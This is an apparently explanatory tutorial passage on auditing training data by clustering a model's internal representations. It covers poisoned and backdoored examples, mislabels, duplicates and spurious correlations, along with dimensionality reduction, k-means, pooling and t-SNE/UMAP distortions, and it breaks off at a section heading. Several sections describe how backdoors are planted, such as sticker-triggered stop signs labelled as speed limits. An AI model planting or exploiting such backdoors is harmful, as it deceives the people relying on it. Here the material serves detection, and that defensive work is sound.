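# Auditing training data by clustering a model's internal representations

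## What training-data faults look like inside a model

Neural networks often learn from millions of examples, and any collection of that size contains some bad ones. An annotator may have clicked the wrong label, the same photograph may appear forty times, or someone may have planted pictures. Nobody can check every example. One way to narrow the search is to run the examples through a trained network, record the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, and look for examples whose numbers group in unexpected ways.

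An image classifier is a network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list of classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, split such a network into two parts. All layers but the last turn the input x into a vector h(x). The last layer multiplies h(x) by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class to get one score per class. The highest score decides the label. The vector h(x) is a representation, the list of numbers that a model computes internally for one input. These numbers are also called the activations at a given layer. Every layer has its own representation, and the examples below mostly use the last one before the scores.

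The last layer only computes weighted sums, so two inputs with almost the same vector get almost the same scores. Training also pulls the vectors of examples with the same label closer together. Papyan and colleagues measured this effect in three families of network on seven image datasets, and continued training after the networks made almost no errors on the training data. The vectors of each class moved closer to their mean, and the networks came to assign each input to the class with the nearest mean.

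Closeness between internal representations has little to do with raw appearance. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper on the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, compared photographs by their 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer. The training images nearest to a photograph of a dog or an elephant showed the same kind of animal in a variety of poses, and their pixels were generally not close to those of the original photograph. The same is true of text. The vectors can also come from a separate embedding model, which is used only to turn inputs into vectors. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes using such models to find repeated texts and images.

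### The four faults

A poisoned example is one that someone altered to change what the model learns. The aim is often a backdoor, a learned response to a trigger pattern that leaves behaviour on ordinary inputs unchanged. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, give the example of an attacker who adds photographs of stop signs with a sticker to the training data and labels them as speed limits. The trained network still classifies ordinary signs correctly, but it classifies a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit (the target class). Because the networkIdentifies genuine speed-limit signs by their own features and the doctored pictures by stop-sign features plus the sticker, the class should contain two groups of vectors. If the attacker supplied less than half of the class, the smaller group is the poisoned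 one.

Poisoned examples may not form a separate cluster. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes using verified examples to clean poisoned data, describes this separation as an assumption. It also considers attacks that use no trigger and leave every label correct.

A mislabeled example is one whose recorded label is wrong by accident. The image itself is ordinary, so a network that has learned to recognise dogs well should place a dog among other dogs even if its label says "cat". The mislabeled example then appears as a single point among neighbours with a different label. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, measure this as the share of an example's K nearest neighbours whose recorded label differs from its own. They set K to the square root of the size of the example's class, so a class of 2,500 images gives 50 neighbours. However,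 large networks can memorise wrong labels. When that happens, the shrinking towards class averages that Papyan and colleagues measured should move the mislabeled dog in among the cats, where its neighbours' labels match its own.

Exact copies have the same vector, and a near-duplicate, which repeats another example in substance without being identical, has a vector very close to that example's. Many copies form a tight cluster. It is harder to decide how similar two examples must be to count as duplicates. For images, *MONET* (2026), a large open dataset of captioned pictures, uses a similarity cut-off of 0.75. Pairs above the cut-off were crops, flips, colour shifts and watermarked versions of one picture, while pairs below it were related but visibly different, such as separate frames from one series, and were kept. For text, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*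 (2026) examined 128,408 pairs of training and test items and found that the share of pairs with the same meaning rose almost steadily with their similarity, so any cut-off will miss some duplicates and flag some pairs that are not duplicates. The right cut-off may also depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, documents that look distinct but mean the same come to change the model's weights in the same way during training.

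A spurious correlation is a pattern that goes with a label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) gives the example of waterbird photographs, many of which show a pond or river behind the bird. A model that has learned to rely on the water tends to do worse on a waterbird standing on land. *UNMASK* (2026) formally defines an attribute a and a label y as spuriously correlated when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label, or P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). This condition is too broad on its own because webbed feet also satisfy it, so a person still has to judge which attribute is a valid reason for the label. *UNMASK* also separates the correlations present in the data from the smaller set that the trained model relies on.

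A correlation in the training data can show up in a model's representations only if it has affected the model. It should appear as subgroups that share an irrelevant feature, with waterbirds on water grouped separately from waterbirds on land, for example. *Cluster Paths* (2025) deliberately produced an extreme case by training a small cat-and-dog classifier on pictures in which each cat had a 90% chance of having a red patch and each dog a 90% chance of having a blue one. The activations then clustered almost entirely by patch colour.

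### The audit in six steps

An audit runs in a fixed order: extract, reduce, cluster, inspect, test, act.

The auditor runs every training example through the model and stores the model's internal representation of each one as a vector. When looking for poisoned examples, the auditor then groups the vectors by label and analyzes each class separately.

The vectors may be thousands of numbers long, and in so many dimensions distances distinguish near points from far ones poorly. The second step is therefore dimensionality reduction, which replaces the long vectors with shorter ones while keeping chosen properties. The standard linear method is principal component analysis, or PCA. It finds the direction along which the data varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on, and keeps only the first few. No other linear projection to the same number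 of dimensions preserves more of the variance (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025, in the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*). Analysts commonly keep 10 to 100 dimensions for further computation and two or three for a plot, though many prefer the nonlinear methods t-SNE and UMAP for plots. However, a handful of bad examples adds little to the total variance, so PCA can discard the direction that sets them apart.

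Clustering requires a way to measure distance. Euclidean distance, √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)², is the straight-line distance between two vectors x and y. Cosine similarity, x·y / (|x| |y|), compares their directions and ignores their lengths. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity.

The most common algorithm is k-means, which splits the points into k clusters, where the user chooses the number k in advance. The *Clustering* chapter of the manual for scikit-learn, a Python library, describes three steps. First, the algorithm picks k starting centres, such as k of the points. Next, it assigns every point to its nearest centre. Then it moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. This lowers the sum of squared distances from points to their centres, but the result depends on the starting centres, so users often run the algorithm several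 times from different ones.

The silhouette score then measures how well the clusters stand apart. For one point, let a be its mean distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b its mean distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score for a whole clustering is the mean of s over all points. It runs from −1 to 1. Values near zero indicate overlapping clusters.

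The same steps can be applied to models that write software as well as to image models. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) records the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces their dimensionality, and splits them into two clusters (k = 2).

The remaining steps need more judgement. The auditor inspects a cluster by looking for what its members have in common, then tests any suspected fault against evidence that did not prompt the suspicion. One such test is to retrain the model without the cluster and see how the new model labels the removed examples. De Bodt and colleagues note that plots of dimensionality-reduced data have exposed wrong labels and duplicated samples, but they treat such plots as a source of hypotheses that need separate confirmation. The auditor acts only after testing, by deleting examples, correcting labels, keeping one copy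 of each duplicated example, or leaving the data alone.

### Six points by hand

Suppose the class "speed limit" has six training images, and the model represents each image as two numbers. Images A, B, C and D show real speed limit signs, and E and F show stop signs with a sticker.

| Point | Representation | Position on first PCA axis | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −2.9 | 1.14 | 7.44 | 0.85 |
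| B | (1, 2) | −2.3 | 1.14 | 6.81 | 0.83 |
| C | (2, 1) | −2.2 | 1.14 | 6.74 | 0.83 |
| D | (2, 2) | −1.5 | 1.14 | 6.03 | 0.81 |
| E | (6, 6) | 4.1 | 1.00 | 6.38 | 0.84 |
| F | (7, 6) | 4.9 | 1.00 | 7.12 | 0.86 |

The points lie roughly along a diagonal, and PCA's first axis alone accounts for 98% of their variance. A single number per image, its position along that axis, would be enough to describe them, and it preserves the gap between D and E.

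Suppose k-means is run on the original coordinates with k = 2 and a poor start, with the centres at A and B. C is nearer to A, while D, E and F are nearer to B, so the first clusters are {A, C} and {B, D, E, F}, with means at (1.5, 1) and (4, 4). B is 1.1 from the first mean and 3.6 from the second, so it moves to the first cluster, as does D. The clusters are now {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}, with centres at (1.5, 1.5) and (6.5, 6), and they don't change again. The poison is in a cluster of its own. In the silhouette calculation for point A, a is the mean of its distances to the other points in its cluster (1, 1 and 1.41), and b is the mean of its distances to E and F (7.07 and 7.81). The silhouette score of the whole clustering is 0.84.

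The same audit fails with cosine distance. D and E point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, while B and C, two genuine signs that lie side by side, have a similarity of only 0.8. E would coincide with A and D.

The points can also show a wrong label. If D were labelled "yield" and nothing else changed, none of its three nearest neighbours (A, B and C) would share its label, so its disagreement share would be 1. A's share would be one in three.

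### Clusters in sound data

Without E and F, only four genuine signs remain, at the corners of a square. From the same starting point, k-means returns {A, C} and {B, D}, with a silhouette score of 0.17. Nothing is wrong with these images. K-means split them because it was set to produce two clusters.

Chen and colleagues found that clean classes in real data also split into two clusters. The clusters were often similar in size and never more uneven than 70 to 30, so the researchers needed another check to tell a planted group from an arbitrary half. The silhouette score helped, but not reliably. It was at most 0.11 for clean classes and at least 0.15 for seven of ten poisoned ones, but a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without the poison. The harmless square above scores higher than several of the poisoned classes, so a threshold tuned on one dataset is unreliable on another.

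Part of the trouble comes from k-means itself. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, points out that k-means gives little weight to whether gaps separate the clusters and tends to make them roughly equal in size. The second tendency is a problem because poisoned examples are usually a small minority. Hennig also argues more broadly that data alone cannot reveal which grouping is the real one, because the same objects usually fall into real categories in many ways, so researchers have to decide which kind of group they are interested in.

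Well-separated clusters can also form inside a class when nothing is wrong with the data. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label. They trained a network on only the five merged labels. Within each merged class, they reduced the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE and ran k-means with k = 2, which recovered the original classes. A linear classifier trained on these recovered labels reached 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, about what the same network achieves with the true labels. An auditor looking for a second group inside a class would have found one in all five, even though the images were correctly labelled. Fang and colleagues similarly call measures based on neighbours and cluster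 centres brittle when a class has several natural modes or overlaps with another.

An audit can flag sound examples as well as faulty ones, so no single figure describes how well it works. Recall is the share of faulty examples that the audit flags, precision is the share of flagged examples that are faulty, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound examples that are flagged. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are faulty, and an audit flags 300 examples, including 90 of the faulty ones. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is only about 2% (210 of 9,900), but its precision is 30%, so deleting everything flagged would remove 210 sound examples along with the 90 faulty ones. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) found that some methods for checking satellite-image labels caught nearly all the wrong labels but also flagged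 many correct ones.

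## Choosing the representation and the clustering method

In the hand-worked example, the same six points formed distinct clusters under Euclidean distance but merged under cosine distance. A real audit also depends on several earlier choices, starting with which model turns the examples into vectors.

### The suspect model or an independent one

For detecting backdoors, representations from the model trained on the suspect data have a clear advantage over those from an independent embedding model. *UNIT* (2024), which proposes a way to remove backdoors, ran 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 inputs with a trigger through clean and backdoored models. It then compared the activations of the 1% of neurons in the 12th layer that mattered most for the triggered inputs. The two sets of inputs produced very different activation distributions in the backdoored models but indistinguishable ones in the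 clean model. A network that never learned the trigger barely responds to it, so an auditor who uses an independent embedding model may find no suspicious cluster.

An independent model is better for finding mislabeled examples, because the suspect model may have memorised the wrong labels. The independent model never trained on those labels, so its vector for a dog labelled "cat" should still lie among the vectors for other dogs. Finding near-duplicates requires only a model that places similar content close together, and the same embedding model can serve for many datasets. For spurious correlations, the auditor usually wants to know which patterns the trained model relies on, and this requires that model's own representations.

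Independent vectors can still help find poisoned examples if the auditor has a few confirmed cases. *SAGE* trains its network on a separate image collection and compares every training example with 20 verified clean images and two verified poisons. On CIFAR-10 it found at least 480 of 500 poisons that used no trigger, though it was less effective against backdoors.

A third option is to train a small model on the same data as the large one. The small model's vectors take less compute to produce, and they reflect that data.

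### A comparison on pretraining text

*Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025) tested that third option on the Pile, a large public mixture of text sources. The target was a language model with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The paper compared five kinds of vector. Three came from off-the-shelf models: Universal Sentence Encoder, BERT, and Gecko, which was trained for retrieval. The other two came from a 200-million-parameter version of the target, trained on 200 billion randomly selected tokens (words or pieces of words). One averaged the small model's activations in its last hidden layer. The other averaged the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each input token, so it ignored word order.

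The first test asked whether texts that lie close together are also about equally hard for the target model. The researchers clustered the texts with a version of k-means that keeps clusters similar in size, then took each text's loss, a measure of how badly the partly trained target predicted it. Their score was

V = (variance of the loss over all texts) / (average variance of the loss within a cluster).

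Random clusters score 1, and higher values mean the clusters group texts of similar difficulty. Both kinds of vector from the small model scored well above those from all three off-the-shelf models, at every cluster size and at several stages of the target's training. The small model's vectors also produced the purest clusters, where purity is the share of a cluster that comes from its most common source, such as Wikipedia. Gecko came third on purity but did poorly on loss, so grouping texts by source does not guarantee grouping them by difficulty.

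In the last test, the researchers formed about 170 million clusters averaging five texts each, kept the text nearest each cluster's centre, and trained the target model on the kept texts. They repeated the training three times and averaged the scores over 23 tasks.

| Vectors used to select the texts | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 51.92 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 52.85 |
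| BERT | 53.07 |
| Small model, input token vectors | 53.13 |
| Gecko | 53.30 |
| Small model, last hidden layer | 53.83 |

The gaps are small, and Gecko ranks second only because of LAMBADA, a task in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Gecko scored 40.1 on it, against 31.4 for the input token vectors. Without LAMBADA, the token vectors would come second, with 54.1 against Gecko's 53.9. They also require by far the least computation of the five.

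These results favour a small version of the target over a generic embedding model when the aim is to group texts that affect training in similar ways. They are weaker evidence about finding faults in the data, because Sam and colleagues did not plant any. A small model might fail to learn a rare backdoor that the large one learns, in which case clustering its vectors would miss the poisoned texts.

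### Which layer

Chen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of the suspect model. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adding other layers made detection worse. The last layer suits simple backdoors but not every attack. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) compared poisoned and benign examples of the target class layer by layer and found that the difference tends to peak at one critical layer, which may not be the last.

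Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *FLARE* that the best layer depends on the attack. They plotted 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a tenth of them poisoned, at different depths of a network. In one attack, the attacker stamps a pattern on images from every class and relabels each image as the next class in the list. The poisoned images stood apart in the shallow and middle layers, but the separation faded in the deeper ones. When the attacker subtly warped the images instead of stamping them, most layers showed no clear separation.

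Since an auditor does not know the attack in advance, Hou and colleagues combine all the hidden layers. They put the values on a common scale, take the most unusual value from each of the network's feature maps (the grids of numbers that each layer produces), and join these values into one vector. The last few layers pull the classes apart, which splits the sound examples into many clusters, so the method removes layers from the end, one at a time, until the sound examples form a single cluster.

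Language models show a similar pattern on ordinary tasks. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested every layer of three models on a standard set of embedding tasks. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested three depths in each of three language models. The deepest was best for Llama-3.1-8B, but the middle one was best for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

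Dedicated embedding models are a partial exception because their training shapes the final output directly. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) took each text's overall vector from the last layer and varied which layer supplied the token vectors. One model did best with its last layer, by more than 2.5 points, while another changed by less than 0.8 points between layers 4 and 28. The last layer is a reasonable default for an embedding model, but running the audit at several layers is safer for a suspect classifier or an ordinary language model.

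### From token vectors to one document vector

A language model computes a vector for each token, and the auditor has to reduce them to one vector per document. This step is called pooling. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector, mean pooling averages all the vectors, and max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension.

Most current language models process text from left to right, so only the final token's vector can draw on the whole text. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) gives this as the reason last-token pooling is the most common choice for such models. However, everything in the document then has to pass through a single vector. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) shows mathematically that an early token's influence on the final token's vector can shrink quickly as the network gets deeper. In its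 experiments, the quality of last-token vectors fell sharply as texts got longer, while mean pooling held up better.

Agarwal ran the broadest comparison, with 19 pooling methods, 17 concepts such as toxicity and academic tone, and passages mostly between 300 and 500 tokens long. Agarwal measured how often a linear classifier scored a passage with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Averaging chunk by chunk scored highest, at 0.780. Among the common methods, the plain mean came next (0.770), then the last token (0.764) and the maximum (0.748). The overall differences are small because some concepts were easy for nearly every method and others were very hard for all of them. On concepts of medium difficulty, the chunked average beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11.

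There are cases where another method wins. *ReverseEOL* (2026) uses a prompt that asks the model to condense a text into one word, and with that prompt last-token pooling gave the best vectors. A compromise is a weighted mean in which later tokens count for more. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) gives token i of a text with L tokens the weight

wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L),

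so the weights in a four-token text are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

The choice of pooling method should also depend on the suspected fault. Mean pooling suits near-duplicates because they resemble each other throughout. A backdoor trigger, however, may be only two tokens in a 400-token document, so its vectors would get only 0.5% of the weight in the mean. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that the mean dilutes any signal confined to a few tokens, while the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers. In its tests on company-related text, max pooling was best at detecting social and governance topics, and last-token pooling was best at detecting environmental ones. An auditor looking for short triggers has good reason to try max pooling despite its low average rank.

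### Activations, gradients, influence and features

Activations depend on the input but not its label, so two copies of a dog picture have the same activations even if one is labeled "dog" and the other "cat". A gradient also depends on the label. It measures, for each weight, how the loss on one example would change if that weight changed slightly.

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, show what this means for the last layer of a classifier. Let x be an example's last-layer representation, y its label written as a 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others, and p the model's predicted probabilities. The similarity between the gradients of two examples is then

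(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × (x·x′).

The first factor compares the errors and the second compares the representations. Suppose the model gives a dog picture a 90% chance of being a dog and a 10% chance of being a cat. With the classes in the order cat, dog, the error is (−0.1, 0.1) under the correct label and (0.9, −0.9) under the wrong one. The first factor is 1.62 for two such pictures that are both mislabelled, and −0.18 if one is labelled correctly and the other is mislabelled. Gradients therefore separate pictures that activations would put together. This advantage disappears once the model has memorised the wrong label, because p then matches y and the gradient shrinks towards zero.

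A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so it needs heavy compression. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) first trains the model briefly on 10,000 examples, then uses a random projection to reduce each example's gradient-based vector to 8,192 numbers. *GradSentry* (2026) doesn't use clustering. It treats each example's gradient as a matrix and measures how evenly the matrix's strength is spread over its independent directions. The strength is spread more evenly in poisoned examples, plausibly because they train the model on both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger.

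Influence embeddings go one step further and describe how the training data affects a prediction. The influence of a training example z′ on a test example z is an estimate of how much the loss on z would change if someone removed z′ and retrained the model. The standard formula is

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Listing the influence of every training example on z would take a vector as long as the training set. Wang and colleagues instead approximate H⁻¹ by Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ, where M has few columns and λ is a small diagonal matrix, and define the influence embedding as

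μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z).

The product μ(z′)·μ(z) then approximates the influence. Training data affects test examples with similar embeddings in similar ways, so errors in the same cluster are likely to share a cause. Running k-means on these vectors takes almost no time, and nearly all the computation goes into approximating the Hessian.

The dimensions of all these vectors mean little to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and many of which a person can describe in words. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) run each document through a "reader" model, which need not be the model under audit, and take the maximum value of each of 65,536 features across the document's tokens. For clustering, they record only whether each feature is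 present, then compare pairs of documents by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features present in both documents divided by the number present in either.

An auditor looking for a particular pattern can also restrict the comparison to chosen features. On 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style, this method could cluster by any one of the four, while ordinary embeddings kept grouping the paragraphs by topic. But the method can only find patterns for which the autoencoder has learned a feature. Jiang and colleagues also note that it costs more than ordinary embeddings and was not designed to measure similarity.

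Activations are usually the sensible choice for a first pass because one run of the model produces them. Gradients and influence embeddings are worth the extra computation when the label is in doubt or the auditor wants to trace an error to its source.

### Why distances lose contrast

Distances distinguish points poorly in high dimensions because they vary little relative to their mean. For example, if two vectors each have D coordinates drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the squared distance between them is a sum of D terms. Its mean is 2D, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of D. The standard deviation of the distance itself is about 52% of its mean in two dimensions and about 1% in 4,096 dimensions.

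Suppose a faulty group differs from the sound examples by 6 units in a single coordinate. In 4,096 dimensions, two sound examples are typically 90.5 units apart, and a sound and a faulty example are typically 90.7 units apart. These distances vary randomly by about 1 unit, which hides the 0.2-unit gap. If the auditor could keep only ten coordinates, including the one that differs, the two distances would be 4.5 and 7.5, with about the same random variation.

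Real activations are less extreme because their coordinates are correlated, so the data varies along fewer directions than there are coordinates. Even so, when de Bodt and colleagues turned 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into 768-dimensional vectors, they found the pairwise distances too similar for any two-dimensional plot to reproduce. The first two principal components accounted for less than 7% of the variance.

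PCA keeps only a few directions, and how many to keep is a compromise. Sam and colleagues kept 64 so that they could form very large numbers of clusters, but the clusters grouped texts of similar loss better when they kept more directions. Random projection, which maps the data onto randomly chosen directions, did worse than PCA at every cluster size. Reducing the number of dimensions can also improve the vectors. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), choosing training examples with the better of two reduced representations gave results about 1.4 to 1.5 points higher than choosing them with weighted last-layer vectors.

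Independent component analysis (ICA) can detect a small fault whose direction PCA would discard. It looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. In practice, it finds the directions along which the data looks least like a bell curve. A few poisoned examples at one end of an axis make its distribution lopsided even when they hardly change its variance. *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (2023) uses ICA in this way on radio signals, then runs k-means with k = 2 on the reduced activations.

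Whitening keeps the directions but rescales them. If μ is the mean of the vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair, whitening replaces x with

Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ).

After whitening, every direction has a variance of 1. Suppose the sound examples have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and a tenth of the class is poisoned and sits 5 units away along the second axis. Before whitening, the first axis dominates every distance. If the auditor estimates the covariance Σ from the sound examples alone, whitening shrinks the first axis to a standard deviation of 1 and leaves the gap at 5. If the estimate includes the poisoned examples, they raise the variance along the second axis to 3.25, and whitening shrinks the gap to 2.8. SPECTRE, an earlier defence that *SAGE* uses for comparison, therefore estimates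 the mean and covariance with methods that resist outliers.

Whitening also magnifies directions that contain only noise. A class of 500 images cannot vary in all 4,096 directions, so most of the variances are zero and the formula divides by zero. Running PCA first avoids this, but it helps only if PCA keeps the direction of the fault.

### Four ways to cluster

K-means measures distance to a centre, so it works best with round clusters of similar width. A Gaussian mixture allows for other shapes and widths by describing each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre, width, tilt and share of the data. It gives every point a probability of belonging to each cluster. However, it must estimate a covariance matrix per cluster, which takes 2,080 numbers in 64 dimensions but about 8.4 million in 4,096. A small faulty group has far too few examples to estimate that many.

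Agglomerative clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The clusters' shape depends on the distance measure. Measuring between the two nearest members allows long, winding clusters, while measuring between the two farthest keeps them compact. The user can stop at a chosen number of clusters or at a chosen distance. Sam and colleagues used a fast variant with a distance limit, so no two texts in a cluster lay too far apart.

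HDBSCAN looks for dense regions. For each point, it finds the distance to a neighbour of a chosen rank, such as the tenth nearest, and treats the inverse of that distance as the density. It then gradually raises a density threshold. As the threshold rises, points in sparse regions drop out and large clusters split. The method keeps the clusters that persist longest.

| Method | Cluster shape | Unequal sizes | Noise points | Cost |
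|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Round, similar width | Tends to even them out | Forces every point into a cluster | Low; grows with points × clusters × rounds |
| Gaussian mixture | Stretched or tilted clouds | Copes if the small group has enough points | Gives them low density under every cloud | Higher, mainly in many dimensions |
| Agglomerative | Depends on the merging rule | Can keep a small, distant group separate | Often leaves them as tiny clusters | High in the basic form: 1.25 billion pairs for 50,000 points |
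| HDBSCAN | Any shape, varying density | Copes above a minimum size | Leaves them unassigned | Moderate in few dimensions, high in many |

HDBSCAN seems the best fit for finding a small, tight group of poisoned examples in a looser class, but its standard settings favour large clusters because they score a cluster by adding up a contribution from each member. Hou and colleagues replaced this score with the difference between the density at which a cluster splits and the density at which it first appears, so size no longer affects the score. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) notes that the points HDBSCAN leaves unassigned typically come from all the true classes, so being unassigned is weak evidence of a fault.

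Whichever method they choose, auditors should run it on the reduced vectors rather than on a two-dimensional map. De Bodt and colleagues warn that clustering the map would also pick up its distortions.

### How the choice of k can hide a fault

Suppose a class has 1,000 pictures, of which 490 show dogs indoors, 490 show dogs outdoors and 20 are faulty. The centres of the indoor and outdoor groups are 10 units apart. The centre of the faulty group is 20 units from the indoor centre, at right angles to the line between the indoor and outdoor centres.

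When two groups of m and n points whose centres lie a distance d apart share a cluster, the sum of squared distances that k-means minimises rises by

mn/(m + n) × d².

With k = 2, two of the three groups have to share a cluster. Merging the two large groups adds 24,500 to the within-cluster sum of squared distances, while merging the faulty pictures with the indoor dogs adds only about 7,700. The best solution therefore puts the faulty pictures with the indoor dogs, although they are twice as far from the indoor dogs as the outdoor dogs are. With k = 3, the faulty pictures get their own cluster.

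Separating the faulty pictures sometimes takes a larger k. Suppose each large group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the faulty pictures lie only 3.5 units from the indoor dogs. Giving the faulty pictures their own cluster would reduce the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres by about 235. Cutting either large group in half would reduce it by about 312, so with k = 3 the algorithm splits a large group of sound pictures and leaves the faulty ones in the same cluster as the indoor dogs.

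The same calculation gives a rough rule for k = 2 in a class with one bell-shaped group of sound examples. If a share f of the class is faulty, k-means isolates the fault only when it lies more than about 0.8/√f standard deviations away, measured along the sound group's widest axis. This threshold is 2.5 standard deviations for a fault that makes up 10% of the class, 8 for 1%, and 25 for 0.1%. The silhouette score is a poor guide here because it averages over all points, so a cluster with 2% of them barely affects it.

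One option is to choose a large k and inspect many small clusters. Wang and colleagues automate part of that work for test data. Their method splits the data into a few clusters, then keeps splitting those until it finds a cluster that is larger than a minimum size and on which the model's accuracy is below a threshold. The user sets these two limits instead of k.

Agglomerative clustering and HDBSCAN can also run without a fixed k, but their other settings have a similar effect. If the user sets HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size to 50, the 20 faulty pictures cannot form a cluster of their own, however tightly they group.

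## What t-SNE and UMAP maps distort

Most auditors want to look at the data as well as cluster it, and they usually use t-SNE or UMAP to plot thousands of activation vectors in two dimensions. Both methods are designed to keep near neighbours together, and they lose most other information about distance. How each method places the points determines which features of a map an auditor can trust.

### How t-SNE places points

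t-SNE first converts distances into affinities, which express how likely one point is to count as another's neighbour. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between the vectors of examples i and j, the affinity of i for j is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over every point k except i. Each point's affinities therefore add up to 1. The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The user sets a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and t-SNE chooses each σᵢ to match it. Points in sparse regions get large widths and points in dense regions get small ones. The method then combines the two directions into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points.

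On the map, where example i has position yᵢ, the affinity is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs of different points. t-SNE moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two sets of affinities differ:

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to this sum, while a pair with a small p and a large q adds little. The sum therefore penalises separating two neighbours much more than putting two unrelated points side by side. It also has many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different maps.

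### How UMAP places points

UMAP starts with a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours (15 by default). The link from i to its neighbour j has the weight

w(i→j) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − dᵢ₁) / σᵢ),

where dᵢ₁ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k, or about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. If the weights in the two directions are u and v, the link's final weight is u + v − uv. Unlinked pairs have a weight of zero.

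On the map, the similarity s of two points falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. According to its original description, UMAP minimises

−Σ [w log s + (1 − w) log(1 − s)].

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes points apart. Computing the push for every pair would take too long, so UMAP samples pairs instead. It picks links in proportion to their weights. For each link, it pulls the two points together and pushes one of them away from a few others chosen at random (five by default).

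Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) showed in *On UMAP's true loss function* that this shortcut changes what UMAP optimises. The formula above gives an unlinked pair a repulsion weight of 1. With sampling, the weight is (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)m / 2n, where Dᵢ is the total weight of i's links and m is the number of random points per pull. For 50,000 images and the default settings, this is about 0.0004. On a dataset of worm cells, the formula gave an average repulsion weight of 0.9999, but the actual weight never exceeded 0.0043.

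With so little repulsion, UMAP's target similarity for a linked pair is w / (w + repulsion weight), where w is the strength of the link. Among the 50,000 images, a weak link of 0.1 has a target of 0.996, almost the same as a link of full strength. UMAP therefore pulls nearly all linked pairs as close together as it can, and the map preserves little beyond which points are neighbours. Damrich and Hamprecht reversed the weights on the worm data, so that the farthest of each point's 30 neighbours had the strongest link, and the map looked much the same or slightly better. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points that already lay in a broad ring on a plane, and although it started from the correct layout, it thinned the ring almost to a line.

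The maps also fail to preserve how spread out a cluster is. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) gives an example with two round clusters of 500 points, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 1. UMAP showed them at about the same size and density. An auditor looking for near-duplicates therefore can't rely on their cluster looking unusually tight.

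### Weak clusters can look strong

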